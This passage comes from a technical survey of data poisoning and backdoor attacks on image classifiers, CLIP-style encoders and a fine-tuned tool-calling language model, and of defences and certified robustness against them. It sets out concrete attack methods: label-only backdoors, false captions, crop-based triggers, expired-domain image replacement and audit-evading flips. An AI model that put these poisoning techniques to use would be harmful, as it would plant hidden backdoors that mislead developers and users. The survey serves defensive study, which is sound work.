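Developers often unfreeze the encoder and keep training all of it on their labels, because this usually improves accuracy. The features can then change to fit the flipped labels. Xue and colleagues found that contrastive pretraining delayed this but did not prevent it. Early in fine-tuning, the pretrained network reached high test accuracy even though 80% of the labels were wrong, and it began to memorise the wrong labels later than a network that started from random weights.

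Better pretraining does not necessarily make a fine-tuned model more robust to flipped labels. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three encoders on 15,000 chest X-rays. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it, so guessing scores 50%. With clean labels, DINOv3 scored 90.3%, its predecessor DINOv2 scored 89.0%, and an encoder pretrained on labeled photographs scored 86.4%. When 40% of the labels were randomly flipped, the order reversed. DINOv3 scored 77.9%, DINOv2 scored 80.3%, and the encoder pretrained on labeled photographs scored 80.7%.

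Updating fewer weights may help. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which methods that train only a small set of added weights were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%.

Once a model has memorised wrong labels, its features are unreliable for finding them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned encoders for 40 passes through the data, until the models reproduced 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. These encoders had learned from labeled photographs, but fine-tuning could change a self-supervised encoder in the same way. On the noisiest human-labeled datasets, checking for labels that disagreed with the model's predictions found at most 1% of the errors. Li and colleagues instead examined which weights would change if the model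 trained on each example, and found 31% to 72% of the errors on those datasets. Between 94% and 98% of the labels they flagged were wrong.

### Checking labels against frozen features

A developer can avoid this problem by checking the labels against an encoder that has never seen them. Dey and Islam tested this defense against FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. Their defender has the images and labels but no trusted examples, and does not know which classes the attacker chose. The defender deletes suspicious examples, then trains a ResNet-32 from scratch on the rest.

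Dey and Islam kept the detector, the labels and the measure the same and changed only the features. The detector is a nearest-neighbour check that counts disagreeing labels among each image's 20 closest neighbours. AUROC here is the probability that a flipped label looks more suspicious than a correct one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the attacker wanted the model to classify dogs as cats, the results were:

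| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need to look for bad ones. It rules out the possibility that a small network trained on labels has poor features for this task, because the same network works almost perfectly on the same images until it fits the flipped labels.

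A second detector, a prototype audit, did better at choosing what to delete. It compares each image's features with the average for each class, after leaving out the fifth of each class furthest from its average. Dey and Islam ran it on DINOv2 features and compared it with SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's creators recommended. SPECTRE searches each class for a statistically unusual group in the poisoned model's own features.

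| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Both defences stopped the truck-to-deer attack, but SPECTRE deleted 20% of the training set, while the prototype audit deleted 6%. The audit was also faster, because SPECTRE requires a model already trained on the poisoned data, whereas computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as one training run.

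SPECTRE's disadvantage comes partly from not being given the target class, the one the flipped labels assign. When Dey and Islam supplied it, SPECTRE was roughly competitive on dog-to-cat. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate cluster within a class and ignores the labels of individual images, got much worse on frozen features. Such a cluster forms as the poisoned model learns the backdoor, so there is no reason to expect one from an encoder that never learned it.

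After the audit, the attack still succeeded about 24% of the time on dog-to-cat, and the same was true for cat-to-dog and car-to-truck. Part of this is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on clean labels already classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. The surviving attack therefore added about 18 percentage points on dog-to-cat.

Dey and Islam tried to predict which pairs would be hard to defend. For each pair, they counted the images an attacker could relabel where at least half of the neighbours already had the new label. The count was zero for truck-to-deer, 72 for car-to-truck, 82 for cat-to-dog and 265 for dog-to-cat. The count separated the pair where the audit worked fully from the other three, but did not predict any difference among those three. Of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, and they trained models for only one of those.

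### Better detection without a safer model

A detector with a higher AUROC can leave behind a backdoor that works more often. In the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour check scored 0.967 and the prototype audit 0.951. After each deleted the same number of images, the backdoor still worked on 53.6% of dogs with the neighbour check and 25.7% with the prototype audit. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959 and left attack success at 67.3%.

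AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking of 50,000 images, but the defender deletes only the most suspicious 5% or 6%. Two detectors can rank most images equally well and still differ greatly at the top of the list. The prototype audit did score higher than both alternatives on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top. Dey and Islam also report cases where the worse detector scored higher on this measure, but attack success differed by only about three percentage points, and repeated training runs can vary by nearly as much. The evidence against AUROC is therefore stronger than the evidence against detection scores in general.

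The ranking of the detectors changed again when the attacker knew about the audit. Dey and Islam gave this attacker the encoder, the scoring code and the deletion threshold, and the attacker used them to choose flips that looked innocent. On dog-to-cat, the prototype audit caught only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5%. The neighbour check was also harder to evade. With the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could find 579 flips that passed the prototype audit but only 5 that passed the neighbour check.

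However, evading detection weakened the attack. When the attacker had to stay below a suspicion limit on dog-to-cat, the backdoor worked on fewer than about 30% of dogs even without a defence, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack. Deleting suspicious images then lowered attack success by only another four or five points. Catching more of the flips made little difference. Against flips designed to evade the prototype audit, one defender caught 28% and another caught 45%, but their retrained models differed by only about two points, within the variation between runs. A stronger attacker could probably do better, because this one chose which labels to flip but did not redesign the attack around the audit.

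All of these audit results come from CIFAR-10, with one network, one trigger and 3% of labels flipped. DINOv2 is unusually well suited to that dataset. A nearest-neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of the images correctly, so wrong labels are easy to spot. Li and Wang ran a harder test on skin images, although they flipped labels at random instead of using a backdoor. After flipping 40% of the labels, they kept only those that agreed with a linear probe's predictions. About 18% of the labels they kept were still wrong, and they had discarded nearly half of the correct ones. Training on data filtered this way raised balanced accuracy from 45.4% to 51.9%, compared with 68.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on clean labels.

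## Guarantees against a limited number of label flips

An attacker who knows how a developer finds and deletes suspicious labels can evade the check. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that the prediction for one input would stay the same no matter which labels an attacker changed, up to a stated number r.

The certified number r is a lower limit on how many flips an attacker needs, and any successful attack gives an upper limit. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) searches for small attacks on single predictions, such as one a loan applicant might use to get approved. In one example, relabeling two training images as the digit 4 could make a linear classifier classify a test image as a 4, so no valid certificate for that prediction could cover two flips.

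The developer calculates the certificate from labels that may already include flipped ones. If the attacker flipped at most r labels, the clean labels differ from the developer's in at most r places, so training on the clean labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction can still be wrong, because models trained on clean labels also make mistakes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for at least r flips. Under this measure, the attacker can choose a different set of r flips for each input.

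### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, published the first certificates of this kind for any form of data poisoning. Earlier guarantees covered average accuracy, so they didn't rule out an attack that changed one targeted person's loan or parole decision.

The method deliberately adds label noise. In principle, it flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, and records the classifier's prediction for the test input. It does this for all possible random flips and takes the majority prediction, with p denoting the majority's share of the vote. An attacker's few changes are hard to distinguish from the random flips, so they can shift the vote only slightly.

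To see how slightly, suppose there are two classes and the attacker changes one label from 0 to 1. After the random flipping, that label used to be 1 with probability q and is now 1 with probability 1 − q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is

(1 − 2q) log((1 − q) ÷ q)

for this label. The random flips are independent, so the divergences add up, and r changed labels give r times this amount.

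The attacker needs to bring the majority's share down from p to one half. That takes a divergence of at least

½ log(½ ÷ p) + ½ log(½ ÷ (1 − p)) = −½ log(4p(1 − p)),

which is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability p. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the attacker's r changes produce no more than this. Rearranging gives

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) ÷ (2(1 − 2q) log(q ÷ (1 − q))).

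With p = 0.99, the numerator is log(0.0396) = −3.23. If q = 0.1, the denominator is −3.52 and the result is 0.92, so the certificate covers no flips. If q = 0.4, the denominator is −0.162 and the result is 19.9, so the certificate covers 19 flips. The table gives the number of certified flips for other values.

| Noise q | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
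| 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.45 | 25 | 80 | 137 |

A more laborious calculation that counts the possible label patterns directly certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

Training thousands of classifiers on noisy labels would be slow, and it could not show that a vote is close enough to unanimous. If 10,000 such classifiers all agreed, a developer could say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993, which at q = 0.1 certifies a single flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares on fixed features. Its output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels,

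α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

and it predicts class 1 if the sum is at least one half. The weights α depend on the features but not on the labels. Each random flip therefore changes the sum by a known amount, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits how often the sum lands on the other side of one half. This gives a safe lower value for p without training any of the noisy classifiers, and the resulting certificate holds with certainty.

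### What the noise costs

Classifiers trained on noisier labels agree less often, so p falls as q rises, and they also make more mistakes. Comparing entries in the table of certified flips at the same p therefore overstates the benefit of heavy noise. At q = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so flipping them does no harm, but only because the classifier can't learn anything from them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured this trade-off on 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with features from a network trained on the other eight digits. The first row of the table shows the accuracy of an ordinary classifier under fairly simple attacks, so a better attack could lower those figures. The other rows show guaranteed accuracy.

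| Classifier | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| q = 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| q = 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| q = 0.45 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| q = 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

A classifier that always answers "1" would score about 50% here, and no number of flips could change its answer, so figures near 50% mean very little. The best noise level depends on how many flips the developer expects. Protecting against 2,000 flips reduces accuracy by about a quarter, compared with the undefended classifier when nobody attacks it.

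Harder tasks required much less noise. On a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 23 or fewer flips were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was certifiably right on 81.3% of test images against the same number of flips. By the formula above, certifying an image against that many flips requires that fewer than one classifier in 10¹⁸⁴ disagree with the majority vote. Only a calculated bound could establish this, and Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic to compute it.

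On CIFAR-10, with features from contrastive learning, the method certified correct predictions for half the test images against up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. It did badly on film reviews represented by averaged word vectors. With 100 of the 25,000 labels flipped, the best certified accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Later work suggests that the drawbacks of label noise are hard to avoid when there are many classes. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) trained up to 10,000 models on small random samples of the data and took a vote. They also added noise to the images and labels to protect against an attacker who could change both. Adding label noise gave better guarantees than random sampling alone only on two-class tasks. They argue that this is because an image with noise in every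 pixel still contains most of its information, whereas a label is a single value and the model's only guide to what it should learn.

### Giving each label to one classifier

A developer can also limit the damage by limiting how many classifiers each label affects. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training labels among k classifiers, so that each label is used to train only one of them. The classifiers vote on each test input, so an attacker who flips one label can change at most one vote.

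In SS-DPA, the version designed for label flipping, all the classifiers share features that an encoder learned from the full set of unlabeled images. Each classifier learns from only a few dozen labels, which would be far too few without good features. The developer sorts the images by their pixel values and deals them into groups in that order, so flipping a label cannot move an image to another group. Training must also be exactly repeatable, with fixed random seeds, because the proof requires a group with unchanged labels to produce the same classifier every time.

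Suppose 1,200 classifiers vote on an image of a handwritten 3, with 900 votes for "3", 200 for "8" and the rest scattered among other digits. Each classifier the attacker overturns can move one vote from "3" to "8", which narrows the 700-vote gap by two. After 350 flips, the vote is tied at 550 each. Ties go to the lower-numbered class, so "3" wins and the certificate covers 350 flips. If "8" had received 900 votes and "3" had received 200, the tie would have gone to "3" and the certificate would cover 349 flips.

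With k classifiers, a certificate can cover at most about k ÷ 2 flips, even when the vote is unanimous. More classifiers therefore allow larger certificates, but each classifier then has fewer labels to learn from. The table shows the number of flips for which half of all test images were both correctly classified and certified. Ordinary accuracy is the vote's accuracy without an attack.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Labels per classifier | Certified flips | Accuracy of one classifier | Ordinary accuracy |
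|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 485 | 80.8% | 95.6% |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 645 | 57.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 124 | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 75.8% | 89.0% |

With 3,000 classifiers on MNIST, each is right only 58% of the time, but their combined vote is right 94% of the time. Smoothing did much worse, certifying fewer than 200 flips on MNIST by the same measure, with an ordinary accuracy below 60%. Training the 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers takes about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the encoder.

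These certificates also apply to label-only backdoors such as FLIP, as long as the developer calculates the certificate for the image with the trigger in it. A certificate for 392 flips would cover FLIP's 300-flip attack but not its 1,000-flip attack. The larger attack could still fail, because the certificate is calculated for the worst possible flips, while FLIP is built to fool a single network.

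The guarantee can be far stronger when the unlabeled images fall into clear groups. For the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi first sorted the unlabeled images into two clusters, then gave each of 13,007 classifiers a single labeled image. Each classifier gave a test image the same label as its own image if both were in the same cluster, and the opposite label if they weren't. The vote therefore used all 13,007 labels to decide which cluster contained the 1s and which the 7s. It was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct prediction was certified to withstand 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels.

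### Counting the flips each classifier can take

SS-DPA's guarantee assumes that one flipped label can change a classifier's prediction. That is plausible for a classifier trained on 20 labels, but very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. With ten classifiers, the assumption limits the certificate to five flips, however robust the classifiers are.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, replace the assumption with a calculation. Their method, EnsembleCert, first calculates how many flips it would take to make each classifier vote for each other class. It then finds the fewest flips an attacker would need to change the overall result.

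Suppose three classifiers agree on a two-class task, and overturning them would take 40, 50 and 60 flips. SS-DPA certifies only one flip, because it assumes that two flips could overturn two classifiers. The smallest successful attack needs 40 + 50 = 90 flips, so EnsembleCert certifies 89. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote from the leader to a third class, which reduces the leader's margin over the runner-up by one vote instead of two but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem, which EnsembleCert can solve in time that grows with the square of the number of classifiers.

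The harder part is working out how many label flips each classifier can withstand. Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed ScaLabelCert to do this, using a mathematical result about very wide neural networks. As the layers of a network grow towards infinite width, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel method, such as a support vector machine. Kernel methods predict from measured similarities between the test input and the training examples. If the developer also strongly limits how much any single example can influence the classifier, the prediction becomes a sum of the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the test input.

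The best attack on such a sum first flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. Suppose five training labels contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the largest brings the total to 2, and flipping the next largest brings it to −4, which changes the prediction. No single flip can change it, so the exact certificate is one flip. For a two-class task, ScaLabelCert does the same with thousands of labels by sorting their contributions and going down the list. With more classes, it can still find the exact certificate for a single network, but for EnsembleCert it calculates close upper and lower limits on the number of flips needed to change the prediction to each other class.

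On CIFAR-10, ten classifiers certified a median of 219 flips, while 1,000 classifiers of the same type certified 173. The paper's headline figure of up to 26.5% more certified flips with a hundredth of the classifiers comes from this comparison. On MNIST, 12 classifiers certified 356 flips and 1,200 certified 82. Both comparisons used strongly regularised kernel regression, in which no single label has much influence. With weak regularisation, larger numbers of classifiers certified more flips.

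The median of 219 flips is still below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 linear classifiers, and it is easier to achieve because it leaves out images that the model gets wrong. EnsembleCert's advantage is therefore that it needs far fewer classifiers, which raises the question of whether splitting the data helps at all. Some predictions of a single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 were certified at up to 1,000 flips, while 1,000 classifiers under SS-DPA cannot certify anything beyond 500.

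ScaLabelCert's results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output gets closer to the kernel method's as its layers get wider, but the certificate doesn't account for the error that remains at any finite width. EnsembleCert itself can use any base model for which it is possible to calculate how many flips would change a prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried it with linear classifiers smoothed by random label flips, and with ordinary finite classifiers whose possible weights they tracked through training. EnsembleCert improved on SS-DPA in both cases, but the tracking was so computationally demanding that they tested only a small number of groups. Even with the kernel method, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took from 5 seconds with 50 classifiers to almost 2 minutes with 500.

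### Larger tasks, generated text and poisoned features

Most of these results come from small images in ten classes or fewer. Levine and Feizi tested at most 43 classes, on German traffic signs, where they certified robustness to 176 flips using 400 classifiers. Splitting the labels becomes difficult with many more classes. With 1,000 classes, for example, a group of 50 labels would miss at least 950 of them.

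The certified numbers are also small compared with what one contributor may control. A crowd worker who labels a tenth of CIFAR-10 supplies 5,000 labels, nearly 13 times the 392 that the best SS-DPA model could tolerate for half the test images.

Generated text is harder to certify because a language model writes one token at a time and each token affects all the later ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is no use if an attacker can change the third. Most changes to the wording are also harmless, so a proof that no word can change is stricter than users need. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates stability, meaning that the text cannot change at all, from validity, meaning that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output.

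They tested validity on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 groups, fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each, and combined the copies' outputs by voting. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system produce a different valid tool call. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, but an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. The guarantee covers only changes to the fine-tuning examples, not poisoning of the original model.

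Certificates for free-form answers are much weaker. When Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of models on preference data, they could guarantee that, on average, only about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same if one training example were changed.

The strongest certificates for classifiers also depend on trustworthy features. Smoothing and SS-DPA assume that the attacker changes only labels, not images. All the classifiers in SS-DPA use the same encoder, so an attacker who poisons the encoder's training images could change every vote at once, and the certificate would no longer hold.

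Levine and Feizi also offer a version, called DPA, that drops this assumption. Each classifier learns its own features from the images in its group, so adding or removing one training example affects only one vote. On MNIST, DPA certified half the test images against 509 added or removed examples. On CIFAR-10, it certified half against only nine, with an ordinary accuracy of 70%, because each group has too few photographs for a classifier to learn good features. A developer who wants accurate predictions on such images therefore has to rely on an encoder trained on a large shared collection, often gathered from the web.

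## Mismatched captions and images in encoder pretraining

The images in such a collection have no class labels for an attacker to flip. But training still needs a signal for which inputs should have similar features, and an attacker can corrupt that signal instead. The signal is usually the caption for pictures from the web, while for images without text it is the rule that two views of the same image should have similar features.

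### Captions as labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of image-text training. Its image encoder and text encoder produce features of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet so that each image's features would be similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions.

Training works on a batch of N pairs at a time. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between the features of image i and caption j, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model gives image i's own caption the probability

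exp(s(i, i) ÷ τ) ÷ [exp(s(i, 1) ÷ τ) + … + exp(s(i, N) ÷ τ)],

where τ is a number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss for the image is minus the logarithm of this probability. A second loss does the same in reverse, picking the right image for each caption, and training reduces the average of the two.

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the captions in the batch in place of the classes. Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1. A photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other two, which gives a loss of 0.04. If its own caption is instead false and has a similarity of 0.1, while another caption in the batch describes dogs and has a similarity of 0.5, the loss is 4.04. Training lowers this loss by raising the similarity between the photograph and the false caption, much as training a classifier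 would fit a flipped label.

A developer can use the finished model as a classifier without any labeled images, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. Developers also commonly keep only the image encoder and train a linear probe on its features.

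### Three false captions among three million

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to study poisoning of contrastive training on images and captions. The attacker chooses one image and a wrong class, such as "basketball", and adds several copies of the image to the training data with captions about basketball. Strictly speaking, this is data injection, but the false captions teach the model to associate the image with the wrong class, as flipped labels would.

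"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" tests attacks on models trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. Each attack tried to make the zero-shot classifier assign a random image to a random one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Attacks with three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, succeeded 40% of the time. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, attacks with 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time.

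The backdoor attack added a small patch, covering less than 1% of the image, to many different images and gave each one a caption about the target class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images did not measurably fall.

Carlini and Terzis also found evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed about equally strong as they varied the dataset size from 50,000 to 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

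Anyone who can post images online could attempt such an attack. Huang, Erfani and colleagues note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) that curators tend to publish these datasets as lists of links. Someone who buys an expired web address can therefore also replace the image at that address.

### Why a flipped class label is more direct

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes, so it can fit a wrong label only by changing how it classifies that image. With a false caption, training can lower the loss by moving the image's features towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants. It can also move the caption's features towards the image's, or do some of each. If mostly the caption's features move, the text encoder learns an odd representation of one sentence and the image keeps its correct class.

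Carlini and Terzis dealt with this by using varied captions about the target class, which makes it easier to change the features of one image than those of every caption.

The attacker also does not control the final classifier, because someone else chooses the classes and may train a new classifier on the encoder's features. This made little difference to attacks on a single image, where the linear probe was vulnerable whenever the zero-shot classifier was. But a backdoor could work on the zero-shot classifier and fail on a linear probe that used the same encoder, and Carlini and Terzis did not find out why.

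### Two crops of one image

Image-only contrastive training matches altered copies of the same image, so it has no captions to falsify. The most important alteration is random cropping, which an attacker can exploit with an image whose crops show unrelated things.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, developed an attack of this kind called CorruptEncoder. The attacker places the trigger and an object from the target class, such as a hunting dog, in different parts of an unrelated scene. Sometimes one random crop contains only the dog and the other only the trigger. Training then makes their features more similar, as if the trigger were another view of the dog.

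The poisoned encoder maps any picture containing the trigger to features like those of a hunting dog. An unsuspecting developer then trains a classifier on the encoder's features, using correct labels. The classifier learns from real hunting dogs to label such features "hunting dog", so it gives the same label to any picture with the trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's data, but the target class has to be one that the developer's classifier uses.

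Zhang and colleagues pretrained encoders on about 130,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, of which 650 (0.5%) were poisoned. The attacker had only three pictures of the target object. The table compares CorruptEncoder with SSL-Backdoor, an earlier attack that puts the trigger on pictures of the target class. All the later classifiers learned from clean labels.

| Later task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, CorruptEncoder | Success, SSL-Backdoor | Success, CorruptEncoder |
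|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 69.3% | 69.6% | 5.5% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 60.8% | 61.2% | 14.3% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 55.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 70.8% | 69.7% | 1.0% | 89.0% |

The poisoning rate is 50 times that of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, but the number of poisoned examples is only about twice as high. Neither an accuracy test nor an audit of the developer's labels would reveal the problem, because accuracy is normal and every label is correct. Certificates against label flips do not cover it either, since they depend on the encoder being trustworthy.

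Zhang and colleagues proposed taking both crops from nearby parts of the image, so that they usually show the same thing. On the 100 other ImageNet classes, this reduced attack success from 89.9% to 0.9%, but accuracy fell from 61.2% to 56.3%. Training without random crops also stopped the attack, but accuracy was only 31.1%. A third option was to train a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean images only. With a clean set a fifth the size of the pretraining data, attack success was 1.0% and accuracy was 58.7%. This option works only if the developer already has many images known to be clean.

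### Replacing captions during training

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, a defence for image-text training that breaks the link between an image and its false caption. It is based on the observation that the model's representations of a poisoned image and its caption stay far apart early in training. Many clean pairs link pictures of deer to captions about deer and push the model in the same direction, but a picture of a deer with a caption about trucks gets little support from other pairs.

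In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP replaces each image's caption with the one most similar to the image from a pool of other captions, about 2% of the size of the dataset. A clean image usually gets a caption much like its own, while the poisoned deer image gets one unrelated to trucks. Throughout training, RoCLIP also makes random changes to images and captions, such as cropping a picture or replacing a word with a synonym.

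Yang and colleagues tested the defence RoCLIP on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. It reduced the attacker's successes from 15 of 16 chosen images to two, and a backdoor's success rate from 78% to zero. Linear probes mostly became more accurate, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%.

Much of the benefit came from the random changes. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, these alone reduced the success rate of attacks on chosen images from 75% to 12.5%, and the backdoor's from 42.3% to 0.3%. Adding the caption pool brought both rates to zero but also reduced linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1%, still above the undefended model's 62.1%.

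Against heavier poisoning, RoCLIP has to replace the captions in every second pass, which lowers its accuracy more. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) reported that zero-shot accuracy then fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points across ten datasets. The paper proposed a replacement, SafeCLIP, which first trains the image and text encoders mostly separately, then matches images with captions only for pairs that already look consistent. In a dataset of a million pairs, about 11% qualified at first, and the poisoning rate among them was less than a hundredth of the original 0.05%. SafeCLIP gradually admits more pairs, and its average accuracy was about the same as ordinary CLIP's.

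Both defences did worse in later tests. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares them with OTCCLIP, a variant of RoCLIP that matches parts of an image with individual words in a caption. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against more carefully written false captions. The table shows how often attacks on chosen images succeeded. Every test used a million pairs from Conceptual Captions.

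| Test | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoCLIP test | 93.8% | 12.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Original SafeCLIP test | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| OTCCLIP test | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP test | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% | Not tested |

These figures are based on few images (16 in the first two tests and 24 in the last), and the training settings differed. Yao and colleagues also ran an older attack, which succeeded 25% of the time under SafeCLIP, so the better captions explain much but not all of the 64.2%. The original SafeCLIP experiments used 48 passes through the data, while Yao and colleagues used ten, which may account for some of the rest. OTCCLIP has the best results so far, but Yao and colleagues did not test their captions against it, and its matching step needs extra computation.

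Yao and colleagues also tested an attack that aims to change the text encoder. They planted a trigger phrase in captions so that adding the phrase to an image search would bring up pictures of the attacker's chosen class. Without a defence, a picture of that class came first in 98.7% of searches. SafeCLIP reduced this to 61.0%.

### Finding the poisoned pairs

A developer who controls pretraining can also try to delete the poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues train a model on the suspect data, then use its image features to compare each image's distance from its nearest neighbours in a random batch with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. A poisoned image tends to lie in an unusually sparse region.

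The low poisoning rate that makes these attacks practical also isolates the poisoned images from each other. At a rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 1,024 images contains a poisoned one only about a tenth of the time, and rarely two. Images with the same trigger have similar features, so they should be close neighbours when they do appear together. Koh and colleagues had used tight groups of poisoned points to defeat a neighbour check on ordinary classifiers.

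Huang and colleagues deleted the most suspicious 10% of Conceptual Captions and trained new models on the rest. Most backdoors then worked less than 1% of the time, with little loss of accuracy. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, though training the first model took about 100 processor-hours. Detection was less reliable with a vision transformer, the type of network in many current encoders, than with the older ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other network on what remains.

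The method also found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in Conceptual Captions and made up about 0.03% of the dataset. Huang and colleagues recovered a cake-like pattern from their own model, and pasting it onto other images changed the model's answer 92.4% of the time. They recovered a similar pattern from a public model trained on a larger caption dataset, where it worked 98.9% of the time.

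All these experiments used small models. Huang and colleagues' models classified about 17% of ImageNet images correctly without labels, far fewer than encoders in practical use, and the largest dataset Carlini and Terzis poisoned was less than a twentieth the size of CLIP's. Poisoning 300 pairs had a steady effect in datasets of up to 3 million pairs, which suggests that a large dataset gives limited protection, but does not show how many an attacker would need to poison among CLIP's 400 million.

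### Encoders from an untrusted source

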